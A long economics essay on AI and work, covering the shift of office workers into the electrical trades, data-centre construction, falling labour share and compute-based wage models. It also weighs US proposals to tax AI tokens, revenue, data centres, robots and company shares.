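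The evidence that office workers are moving into the trades is indirect. Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, according to the National Electrical Contractors Association. At Midwest Technical Institute, a for-profit group of training schools in Illinois and Missouri, enrolment in electrical programmes has grown by more than 400% in four years, though only to about 400 students. The typical student there is in their mid- to late twenties and has already tried something else. Some may be graduates who never found office work, but neither source separates them from warehouse workers or former soldiers.

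Applications far exceeded the number of places, so the main barrier for now is how many apprentices employers and unions will take on. That number is growing. BlackRock is spending $100 million and the hardware chain Lowe's $250 million on training plumbers, electricians and heating technicians, according to Fortune. Meta has set up a scheme with the property firm CBRE to train data-centre technicians, and Google has given $15 million to expand the supply of electrical workers. The Wyoming official expects to train at least 100 apprentices a year until 2030, in a district where he hopes to keep 400 to 500 electricians busy. If most of them finish and stay, the local workforce will have grown by more than half by the early 2030s, even if data-centre construction there has stopped.

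Low pay during training is a second barrier for people who already have a career. The Newport News apprentice started on about $42,000, less than half of what the median graduate earns, and even his expected wage once he qualifies is more than $20,000 below that median. An employed analyst therefore has little reason to switch, though a 24-year-old graduate working in a café might well do so.

The trades are also small, so even a modest inflow could matter once it got past the barriers. If 1% of the 17.8 million office and administrative support workers lost their jobs and became electricians, they would fill every electrician opening the government expects for about two and a half years. In practice, almost all of them would go elsewhere, probably into jobs that are easier to enter. The electrical, plumbing and heating trades can absorb only a small share of a large displacement, so they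 can be a good choice for an individual but not a solution for office workers as a group.

### Injury and what tradespeople advise

Many people who could enter the trades don't want to, and experienced tradespeople often discourage them. Jesse Smith writes in *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* (2026) that when he was an apprentice more than 30 years ago, the older men badgered the younger ones to go back to school. He says most people who now urge teenagers into the trades have degrees themselves.

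Smith's main objection is the harm to the body. At 20 he broke both heels in a construction accident, and surgeons rebuilt one with bone from his hip. He says nearly every tradesperson knows someone who has missed months of work through injury, and many know someone the job disabled or killed. The dangers come from ordinary tasks, as when roofers fall or power-line workers die of electric shock. The government's profile of electricians lists shocks, falls and burns as common injuries, and also mentions cramped spaces and long periods of kneeling.

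Some of a tradesperson's wage compensates for physical risk, so a plumber who earns as much as an office worker but whose knees give out at 55 is worse off. But the danger also keeps people out of the trades, which supports the pay of those who stay. Smith thinks people in rich countries are becoming less willing to accept such risks, and finds that those he coaches through home repairs are often extremely afraid of breaking something.

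His objections about money are less convincing. He argues that trades wages are not rising quickly and that most of the gains around the pandemic went to a few trades. The employer survey's figures for electricians support him, but construction pay as a whole has risen about 8% in real terms since 2022. His argument about college is stronger. A degree still raises lifetime earnings by a large amount on average, and the average in-state student at a public university paid under $2,500 in tuition and fees in 2024 after grants, far below the $200,000 that advocates of the trades often cite.

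Official pay figures also miss the 7% of electricians who work for themselves. Fore describes Jacob Palmer, who started an electrical business at 21. The business took in more than $100,000 in his second year, before paying for a van, tools, materials and insurance.

### When construction slows

Data centres need large crews during construction but few people afterwards. Nathan Hall, an administrator at a community college in Louisiana near Meta's largest site, told Fore that they will be "the new oilfield". He meant it as praise, but oilfield towns are known for busts as well as booms. Jason Dedon, who runs an IBEW branch in Baton Rouge, warned that even the biggest projects end.

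The 2008 recession shows what could follow. It brought unemployment first and then years of stagnant pay. Nearly one in four of the IBEW's construction members had no work during the recession. Median weekly earnings for electricians who kept their jobs rose from $807 in 2008 to $888 in 2010, but were still $888 in 2015, when prices were nearly 9% higher than in 2010. Heating technicians' earnings fell from $824 to $806 between 2010 and 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

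Over a longer period, the cycles in pay have almost cancelled out. Electricians' median weekly pay was $701 in 2000. After inflation, it was about 5% below its 2000 level in 2024 and, if the household survey's sudden jump is real, about 5% above it in 2025.

Some things would soften a fall this time. In Wyoming, developers stagger their projects so one starts as another ends, which the union official thinks will keep his members working for five or six years. Electricians can also move to power plants, hospitals and military bases, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the national grid to need upgrading to meet rising demand for electricity. If interest rates fell, homebuilding could replace some of the lost work. But moving between projects often means moving house, and local opposition over noise, water and power is already leading some areas to restrict new data centres. An end to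 the boom would probably leave electricians with work but without the premium, and apprentices who joined because of it would qualify just as the extra demand disappeared.

### Robots on building sites

A slowdown in construction would reduce demand for trades workers temporarily, while robots that could do their work would reduce it permanently. Levanon calls the effect of robotics on manual jobs an open question, and Fore reports that Elon Musk and other executives expect robots to take over parts of skilled trade work, probably years from now. Job advertisements for robotics technicians have risen 107% since late 2022, which shows that companies are installing more robots, though most of those technicians work in factories and warehouses, where the surroundings are predictable.

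Specialised machines already do single repetitive tasks on building sites. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan, and a small wheeled printer from Dusty Robotics marks wall layouts on bare floors. Each saves a crew some hours but doesn't replace a trade, because someone still has to run and connect the cable and take responsibility for the result.

Electricians' duties suggest that robots may spread next to new data centres and reach residential repair last. New buildings are often easier to wire than old ones because the wiring is still accessible, according to the government's profile. Repair means finding a fault in a building that somebody else altered decades ago, then reaching it, perhaps in a crawl space. A new data centre, with its long rows of identical equipment, would therefore be much easier for a robot to work in than a 1950s kitchen. Data centres also have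 the highest wages and the most expensive delays, so their builders have the most to gain from automating. The part of the trade that now pays best may therefore be the first to face competition from machines.

AI could also affect the trades without robots. Much of a repair visit is diagnosis, which is cognitive work. A less experienced worker could do more of it with a phone app that identified and explained a fault from an image of a fuse box. Licensing rules would reserve the wiring itself for qualified electricians for some time, as they reserve medical practice for doctors. Pay would have less protection in trades that many states don't license. Kording and Marinescu assume that machines will remain poor substitutes for people in physical work. Whether they do matters as much to a 20-year-old apprentice, who has 45 years of work ahead, as the number of data centres does to a 55-year-old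 foreman.

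## How much of the gain would go to owners instead of workers?

Trades workers can catch up with high-skill workers while both fall further behind the people who own companies and data centres. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If AI raises total income to 130 and workers get half, their income grows from 60 to 65, while owners' income grows from 40 to 65.

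The workers can be split into cognitive and physical workers. If cognitive workers' income rises from 40 to 41 and physical workers' from 20 to 24, physical workers' income rises from 50% of cognitive workers' income to 59%. Karp predicted a shift of this kind. But physical workers' income also falls from 50% of owners' income to 37%.

### The labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, including benefits as well as wages. The headline figure covers non-farm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. It was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The bureau first estimated 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, then revised this to 52.7%,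 the lowest since the series began in 1947.

A broader measure gives a lower share. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of all US income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The two levels aren't comparable, because total income includes items the business measure leaves out, such as the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

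Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts workers' share of business output at 63.9% in early 2000. If they still received that share of today's output, their pay would be about 21% higher. Since 2022, the ratio of college graduates' pay to other workers' pay has fallen by about 5%. The split between workers and owners has therefore mattered more to the typical worker than the split among workers.

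Workers' share of output can fall even when their pay rises. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%, so most of the extra output did not go to workers.

AI can't have caused most of the decline in workers' share of income, since the share had already dropped to its recent range by the 2010s. GDN Online attributes the long fall to weaker unions and globalisation. Even the recent productivity gains predate AI, according to Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who credits a decade of earlier automation, capital spending and a pullback in hiring by firms that had overstaffed after the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

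The pattern of profits across industries supports Daco. In *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) compared profits in 2019 with those in the second quarter of 2026, a period in which GDP grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation. Profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and by 270% in the information industry, where AI may well have helped. But they also rose by 292% in chemicals, which is largely drugs, and by 590% in fossil fuels.

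AI could still lower the labour share from its current level. When software takes over a task, the money that used to pay for the task goes to the software's owner. In the earlier worked example, where AI produced as much cognitive output as all the cognitive workers, its owner collected 0.22 of an income of 1.33, or 17%.

But the owner's share doesn't keep growing in that example. If AI produced nine times as much as the cognitive workers, its owner would get only 8% of all income, cognitive workers 1% and physical workers 91%, because physical output would be the scarce input. The example leaves out the owners of vans and buildings. It is about as favourable to physical workers as a model can be, and it depends on AI never doing physical work.

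### An economy in which computers can do all the work

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, drops that assumption in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The paper models an economy where the technology exists to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, including physical work, by controlling machines. Some of that work may still not be worth automating, because computing power is limited at any moment and has other uses.

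Wages in this economy depend on how much computing power a worker saves. Suppose that replicating an hour of rewiring takes 60 units of compute. An electrician who does the job frees those 60 units for something else, so employers will pay up to what the units could have produced. If electricians charged more, employers would use machines. If they charged less, employers would compete to hire them until the wage rose. Restrepo's formula for the long run is

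wage = A × CEU

where A is the output that one more unit of compute produces, and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work the person can do. Total output is A times the sum of all the machines' compute and all the workers' compute-equivalent units.

The table shows an invented case in which A is 1, replicating all electricians' work takes 60 units, and replicating all analysts' work takes 40.

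| Compute | Total output | Electricians' pay | Analysts' pay | Owners of compute | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 60 | 40 | 9,900 | 1% |

No one's pay falls, but the labour share shrinks towards zero because the rest of the economy grows. Electricians earn 50% more than analysts in every row of the table. If physical work stays more expensive to replicate than analysis, trades workers in such an economy could permanently out-earn office workers and still receive a negligible part of its income. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood) shows that the most a government could raise by taxing wages would also shrink towards zero as a share of the economy. Workers could also no longer threaten to halt the economy.

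That economy is still some way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so a billion brains would perform 10^25 at the low estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2 × 10^22 operations a second, about 1/500 of that. But nine doublings would close the gap, and a brain's raw speed is a crude guide to how much compute a job needs.

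Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay cannot end up lower than it was before AI. If 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced exactly as people did before, the zone's output would equal those workers' old wages. The rest of the economy would lose the output they add now, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If their current wages were lower than their old ones, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes total output, so this cannot happen.

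The proof covers total wages, so some people can still lose a great deal. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and electricity, and data centres would bid for both. Restrepo concedes that the argument then no longer holds, but thinks the possible loss is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

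The transition matters more than the end point to someone choosing a career now. If computing power limits automation, wages adjust gradually. If the main obstacle is working out how to automate each task, progress is uneven. Workers whose tasks nobody can yet automate earn a large premium because they are scarce, then lose it abruptly when the last of those tasks is automated. In that case, a jump in electricians' relative pay would be temporary.

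In February 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described three scenarios to prepare for. In one, as summarised by the website Dear Hueman, AI agents replace professional and service workers, demand for labour concentrates in a few highly skilled trades, and the owners of capital, along with some "AI superstars", capture almost all economic growth.

### When workers would keep a large share

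Restrepo's result would fail if only people could do some essential work. In his model, the economy cannot keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, and AI eventually does all of it. "Supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, does not have to expand with the economy. People may keep some of it, but only because so many of them are available that their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. The labour share can therefore fall even if some human jobs survive.

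Continued spending on human work as incomes rise would protect workers' share of income. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services that only humans could provide, workers would receive about a fifth of all income however large the economy became. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that demand for human-made goods and services may last. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for a football match or a live band at a wedding.

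Few customers care whether a person or a machine does their electrical wiring as long as it is safe, whereas many parents would want a human nursery teacher even if a machine taught as well. The need for someone on site protects trades workers only until machines can do the work cheaply. That protection may end sooner than the protection that a preference for human company gives some lower-paid jobs.

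Workers could also keep a large share if the machines that replace them multiply slowly. In the table, compute has to grow ninefold for the labour share to fall from 50% to 10%. If compute doubled every six months, that would take about 19 months. If robots and power stations were the limit, and their number grew by 3.4% a year, as American businesses' capital has since 1987, the same fall would take about 66 years, longer than a working life.

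Slow growth in equipment helps workers only when the equipment would replace them. When workers need the equipment, its scarcity raises its owners' income. In the earlier example with a fixed stock of machines, physical workers' pay fell by 36% when their number doubled, while the machines' owners earned more than two and a half times as much as before AI.

### Who earns money from AI now

If most of the gain went to owners, few households would see much of it. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) reports that the top tenth of American households hold 59% of wealth and the bottom half less than 3%. If the 25 that owners gained in the opening example were divided the same way, the top tenth would receive nearly 15 and the bottom half less than 1. These figures cover all wealth, including houses, which are the main asset of many middle-income families,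 so company shares are probably even more concentrated.

Most of the profits from AI go to the companies that supply AI developers. An AI developer rents computers from a cloud provider, the cloud provider buys chips, mostly from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce them. According to Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, TSMC makes more than 90% of AI chips, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft host most of the computing. Companies that make cooling systems, electrical gear and construction machinery also earn more as data centre construction grows, so their owners profit from the same boom that is raising some electricians' pay.

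OpenAI and Anthropic collect more than half of all AI revenue, by Catalyst's count, but it is unclear whether either company now makes a profit. *Convergence* (2026), a blog post from April, gives a projection that OpenAI will burn $665 billion in cash by 2030 and spend more than it brings in until then. It also says Anthropic expected to burn $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $9 billion. These projections are a weak guide to late 2026 because fast revenue growth can make them outdated.

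While AI companies lose money, their investors are in effect paying part of their customers' bills. *Convergence* describes the usual $20 monthly subscription as bearing little relation to the cost of providing the service. Owners can still gain in the meantime, because share prices rise when investors expect later profits, but they lose if those profits don't come.

Gains to firms that use AI are harder to trace. Barr cites an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40% and improved quality by 18%, with the largest improvements among the weakest writers. Such experiments don't show who benefits from the time saved. The employee might go home early, the employer might hire fewer people, or customers might pay less. Economists at the Bank of America Institute found that recent productivity gains were going to corporate profits, according to Fortune, but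 that finding covers gains from all sources, not only AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that total profits rose by $206 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second, but it doesn't separate out AI's contribution either.

These statistics leave out some of the gains to consumers. Someone who gets free help from a chatbot with a tax form is better off, but neither wages nor profits rise. A fall in the labour share could therefore overstate what workers lose, since they are also consumers.

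The Rajans argue that how much of the gain reaches workers depends largely on whether AI companies keep competing. Cheap AI would help a plumber who runs her own firm, because she keeps whatever it saves her. But Barr warns that a few companies could come to dominate, because more data and computing power make better models, and better models speed up the development of the next ones. In a later speech, reported in IANS's *US* (2026), Barr said that competition among AI companies had so far kept access fairly broad.

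In Jackson and Kanik's model of coders, engineers and doctors, all income goes to workers when AI companies compete, because producing AI takes only labour. A monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it, so it hires fewer engineers and replaces fewer coders. Engineers' pay rises less than under competition and coders' pay falls less, so the gap between them is narrower. But the economy produces less, and part of its output goes to the monopolist as profit.

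## Which AI proceeds can be taxed, and who would bear the tax?

The US federal government collects most of its taxes from work, so its revenue would shrink relative to the economy if AI moved income from wages to profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that labour supplies about three-quarters of that revenue. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total and individual income taxes about 49%, and roughly four-fifths of the income tax comes from wages and retirement income. The Congressional Budget Office expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Other rich countries have a similar problem because income tax supplies much of their revenue, about 46% in Canada and 52.4% in France.

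### The tax gap between workers and machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimates that US taxes take 25.5 to 33.5% of the cost of labour but only about 5% of the return on equipment and software, down from about 10% before the 2017 tax cuts.

Taxing labour at 28% and software at 5% can lead a firm to automate a task that a person could do more cheaply. Suppose a worker would do the task for $72 after tax, and a software owner would do it for $93 after tax. The employer has to pay $100 for the worker but about $98 for the software, so it buys the software, even though the worker would have been $21 cheaper without taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren makes the same complaint in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), calling the current system a tax penalty for hiring people.

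The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, disagrees. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu points out that firms can deduct all of a worker's pay from their taxable profit, but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 lets them deduct short-lived equipment at once, which only gives it the same tax treatment as wages.

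Muresianu is right about deductions, but workers also pay tax on their wages, while an immediate deduction frees the ordinary return on equipment from corporate tax. If a company spends $100 on servers and deducts the full cost at the 21% corporate rate, it saves $21 in tax, so the servers really cost it $79. If they bring in $110 a year later, the company pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90. That is 10% more than $79, the same return it would have earned without a corporate tax. If the servers brought in $150 instead, the government would collect another $8.40, which is 21% of the extra $40. Economists call that $40 a rent, meaning a return beyond what the investor needed to make the investment worthwhile.

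Reasons to tax AI include closing this gap and funding help for displaced workers. The main proposals in Congress differ in what they would tax. The table draws on the bills' official records and Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

| Sponsor | What the proposal would do | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warren | Tax the energy that data centres use | Opinion article in May, with no rate |
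| Sanders (S. 4825) | Take 50% of AI companies' shares | Bill in June |
| Warner (S. 5054) | End immediate deductions for AI data centres | Bill in July |
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs (H.R. 10044) | Tax tokens or AI revenue | Bill in August |
| Salinas (H.R. 10102) | Tax data centres' electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill in August |
| Wyden | Tax data centres' receipts and end their tax breaks | White paper in August, bills by late October |

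### Tokens and AI revenue

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the government take 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from the use of their models and redistribute it "in some way", according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). He acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest.

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs propose something similar in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which went to two House committees on 6 August. An AI company would pay either 2% of the value of its tokens, the small units of text or data that models process, or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was higher. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that using two measures stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

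The token test would apply when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company earns from them. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses tokens worth $100 at list prices, 3% of the revenue is $0.60 and 2% of the token value is $2, so the company owes $2. The test would cover AI that a company sells below cost or gives away inside another product. It is less clear whether it would cover AI that companies use themselves. Rep. Greg Casar's press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes a tax on tokens that companies sell, whereas *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking website PRIA, refers to tokens that they process.

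The definition of a token matters much more when the tax is a fixed amount per token than when it is a percentage of the price, because each developer decides how to split text into tokens. If one million tokens sell for $10 and the developer splits the same text into 500,000 tokens at twice the price each, a percentage tax on that text stays the same but a per-token tax halves. A fixed amount also raises the price of cheap models by a larger percentage. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would add 1% to the price of a model priced at $10 per million tokens and double the price of one priced at 10 cents.

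As a candidate for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed taxing large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process, but didn't specify the fraction. If the unit were a token and the tax were a tenth of a cent, it would come to $1,000 per million tokens, 100 times the price of the $10 model. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble". The House bill avoids most of this problem by taxing value and revenue, but Treasury officials would still have to decide the value of tokens that aren't sold separately.

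Open-weight models are harder to tax because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers without paying the developer. Under the House bill, the company that deploys such a model owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An employer could say that it used the model to improve its service and that the staff who left had chosen to go. Tax inspectors would have to judge the employer's motives and find out how many tokens its servers had processed.

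A tax on sales could reach foreign AI companies. European countries already charge value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption, on digital services that foreign firms sell to their residents. But a multinational could avoid a US tax by having a foreign subsidiary buy the AI and send the finished work to its American office. The US government also has little power over a foreign supplier with no American assets.

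The House bill also raises the tax when unemployment rises. According to PRIA's summary, the 2% and 3% rates apply while a broad unemployment rate, which includes people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or lower. This provides insurance against mass job loss, but it would also raise the tax in a recession unrelated to AI. And the tax might not rise in response to the clearest harm so far, graduates taking worse first jobs without becoming unemployed.

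### Who would bear a 3% tax on revenue?

The company that sends the money to the government can raise its prices, pay its suppliers less or accept lower profits. How the cost splits between buyers and sellers depends on how easily each side can respond to a change in price:

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The supply elasticity measures how much more companies would sell if the price rose by 1%, and the demand elasticity measures how much less customers would buy. In the table, the tax is $3 on a $100 sale, customers buy 1% less for each 1% rise in price, and the supply elasticities are invented.

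| | Computing capacity is scarce | Computing capacity can grow easily |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 0.25 | 4 |
| Cost to buyers of AI | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| Cost to AI companies and their suppliers | $2.40 | $0.60 |

When data centres are full, AI companies already charge what customers will pay for the limited capacity, so they have little room to raise prices to cover a tax. The tax then falls on their investors, or on cloud companies and chipmakers if the AI companies can negotiate lower prices from them. Engineers with scarce skills may also earn less. Once companies can build more capacity, they will build it only if customers cover the tax. Owners would therefore probably bear more of the tax in its first years than later. A dominant AI company would absorb more of it than competing ones, because it already charges as much as it profitably can. In the textbook case, where demand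 falls in a straight line as the price rises, it would pass on less than half of the tax to customers.

Businesses that buy AI can also pass the cost on to their customers. Consider an accounting firm with revenue of $1 million that spends $50,000 on AI. If buyers bear $2.40 of a $3 tax on every $100 of AI, the firm's costs rise by $1,200, or 0.12% of its revenue. If all its competitors face the same increase, it can add 60 cents to the price of a $500 tax return. If some of them use less AI, it can't raise its prices as much, and its owners or staff bear the rest.

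The firm's accountants might gain a little, because the software that competes with them costs more. With Kording and Marinescu's elasticity of 2.2 between AI and cognitive workers, a 2.4% rise in the price of AI would lead firms to use about 5% less AI for each worker. But if AI prices keep halving every six months, falling prices would cancel the increase within a week. Even a 10% tax on AI use, which DuckDuckGo's founder said his company would willingly pay, would delay cheaper AI by less than a month. A 3% tax would therefore raise money but save very few jobs. It would also do little to close the gap of 20 percentage points or more that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo found, although the sponsors of the House bill say it would help cancel out the tax break for automation.

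Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on AI probably can't both raise a lot of money and sharply reduce the use of AI, because less use leaves less to tax.

A tax on revenue can also apply to the same product several times. Suppose data centres paid 2% of their receipts and AI sellers paid 3%. A cloud company charges an AI developer $60 for computing and owes $1.20. The developer sells its service to a software company for $100 and owes $3. The software company turns the service into a legal assistant, sells that for $150 and owes $4.50 if the law counts this as selling access to AI. The three taxes total $8.70, or 5.8% of the final price. A company that did all three steps itself might owe only the $4.50, so the tax would encourage companies to merge.

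Korinek and Lockwood would avoid this by exempting business customers and taxing only what households buy. The House bill, as its sponsors describe it, has no such exemption, and Steyer's campaign said his tax would cover large-scale corporate use and spare consumers. Exempting businesses lets a tax raise money with less damage to productivity, but a tax meant to discourage replacing workers with AI has to reach the businesses that do it.

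### Data centres and energy

Data centres are easier to find than tokens. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax their operators at a low single-digit percentage of gross receipts (committee Democratic staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, 2026). The proposal would exempt small company IT departments and small local operators, and it would reduce the tax on older facilities. For example, a data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax, although the largest companies would not get this relief. Wyden was promoting legislation by late October (Bramwell, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, 2026).

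Many big technology companies use their own data centres, so there is no sale to tax. The staff propose to estimate a minimum taxable amount for the largest ones from their costs. If a year's share of the cost of buildings and equipment was $300 million, electricity, wages and other expenses were $100 million, and the law added a 10% profit margin, the company would owe tax on at least $440 million. At a 2% rate, the tax would be at least $8.8 million, even if the company charged its own AI division nothing.

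Wyden would also end the immediate deduction for new data centres, and Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) would end it for AI data centres. Companies would still deduct the full cost of their equipment, but over several years. With the standard five-year schedule for computers and an interest rate of 8%, the delay would cost a company about 2.6% of the price of its servers. This seems too little to stop many projects, which supports Wyden's view that companies would build without the tax break. The Tax Foundation objects that the rule could push investment abroad and would draw arbitrary lines between companies. The same server would get an immediate deduction in a bank's back office but not in a data centre.

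The staff propose to tax data centres in space but leave open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers. This is a serious gap, because a user in Ohio might not notice whether a chatbot's answer came from Virginia or Canada. Companies could send more of their new projects abroad, though they wouldn't all leave, since they also need electricity, fast connections and legal certainty.

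Warren would tax energy instead and charge larger data centres more. Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at sites with more than one megawatt of capacity. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would pay about $8.8 million. Electricity meters make this tax easy to collect, and it gives operators a reason to save power. But it taxes the power used to store photos at the same rate as the power used to run AI models, and it collects less per AI answer as chips become more efficient, even if the answers become more valuable.

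The staff say the largest technology companies would bear most of Wyden's tax, but they also say demand is so high that construction will continue regardless, which weakens that claim. If customers want data centres that badly, operators can pass the tax on to them through higher prices. Operators would bear the tax themselves if a shortage of electricity or land limited how much they could build.

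Electricians could lose too. The staff count skilled labour among the resources that data centres take from housing and other projects, and this competition has helped raise electricians' pay. A tax that slowed data centre construction would free electricians to wire homes, probably for less money. Of all the proposals, taxes on new data centres are the most likely to reduce trades workers' income.

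### Robots and layoffs

A tax on robots or layoffs would charge the employer that replaces a worker. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed special taxes on automating technology and an end to full deductions for equipment, according to Muresianu. Deciding what counts as automation is difficult. Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?" Sanders's share-levy bill defines advanced robotics as mechanical systems that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks at least partly by themselves. That definition could cover a drilling robot on a building site and perhaps one that cleans office floors.

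*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a tax on layoffs and a surcharge for displaced workers. Such taxes could miss most of the harm to young workers so far, which has come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The US already has a version of a layoff tax, since employers pay higher unemployment insurance taxes when more of their former workers claim benefits. Muresianu argues that this makes employers reluctant to hire, especially people changing careers. A layoff tax could therefore hurt the job prospects of the office workers it was meant to protect.

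Economists have a more careful case for taxing robots. Governments know what people earn but not what they could earn, so if they tax high earners heavily to help low earners, some high earners work less. If robots widen the pay gap, a small tax on them narrows the gap before income tax. The tax also makes production less efficient, but when the tax is small, that loss is tiny and the gain outweighs it.

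*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that a robot tax makes sense while workers who trained for routine jobs, and can no longer switch, are still working. When they retire, the best tax falls to zero, because younger workers can choose other careers. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) gives formulas for calculating the best tax from measurements of how robots change wages at each level of pay. It estimates a best robot tax of only a few percent and shows that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality keeps rising.

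Whether this argument supports a tax on AI depends on whether AI widens pay gaps. If Althoff and Reichardt are right that AI will narrow them, a tax would slow a change the theory counts as a benefit, and the same reasoning would favour a small subsidy. If Jackson and Kanik are right that the gap will widen between engineers and the coders AI replaces, the argument would again favour a tax.

The people who need protection are also different this time, because the occupations most exposed to AI pay about twice as much as the least exposed. A temporary tax to protect analysts who are too old to retrain would support people who earn more than most plumbers, and plumbers would pay part of it through higher prices. Office clerks are the exception, since they are highly exposed and earn less than average. The theory therefore offers some support for taxing AI that replaces clerks and much less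 for taxing all AI. It also deals only with wages, so where the owners of AI gain most, the relevant taxes are those on shares and profits.

### Company shares

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would make AI companies pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury owned half of each company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would halve. The act would cover any company that earns more than $200 million from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or large AI models, though Osmonbekov describes the targets as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

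The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz made the case for this kind of tax in *Sharing the Algorithm*, written before the bill existed. They argue that it would reach companies that make no profit yet, as well as the value of their foreign business. They expect shareholders to bear most of the tax, which is reasonable if the levy really is one-time, because the companies already exist and their owners can't undo past investments. But owners who expected a second levy would invest less, and companies could try to keep their AI businesses under the $200 million limit.

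The levy in the bill is partly ongoing, because whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the initial levy, with the Treasury and the original owners holding $50 billion each, and it sells $20 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre worth exactly that much. The company is then worth $120 billion, of which new investors own $20 billion, the Treasury $60 billion and the original owners only $40 billion. The original owners would break even only if the data centre were worth $40 billion, twice its cost.

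Companies would have a strong reason to borrow rather than issue shares, since a loan doesn't trigger the tax. But borrowing is a poor option for AI developers that lose money and depend on selling shares. The rule also covers shares that employees receive as pay, so it would make hiring engineers more expensive. Congress could fix these problems by dropping the tax on later share issues, but companies could then shrink the public's stake by issuing more shares. The Treasury could also buy its portion of each new issue, so that it paid for its half of the data centre.

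The public fund would vote its shares and place representatives on company boards. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Korinek and Lockwood also favour public funds that hold AI shares, but their fund would invest in the companies. This avoids the tax on new capital but requires the government to find the money first.

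### Profits and capital gains

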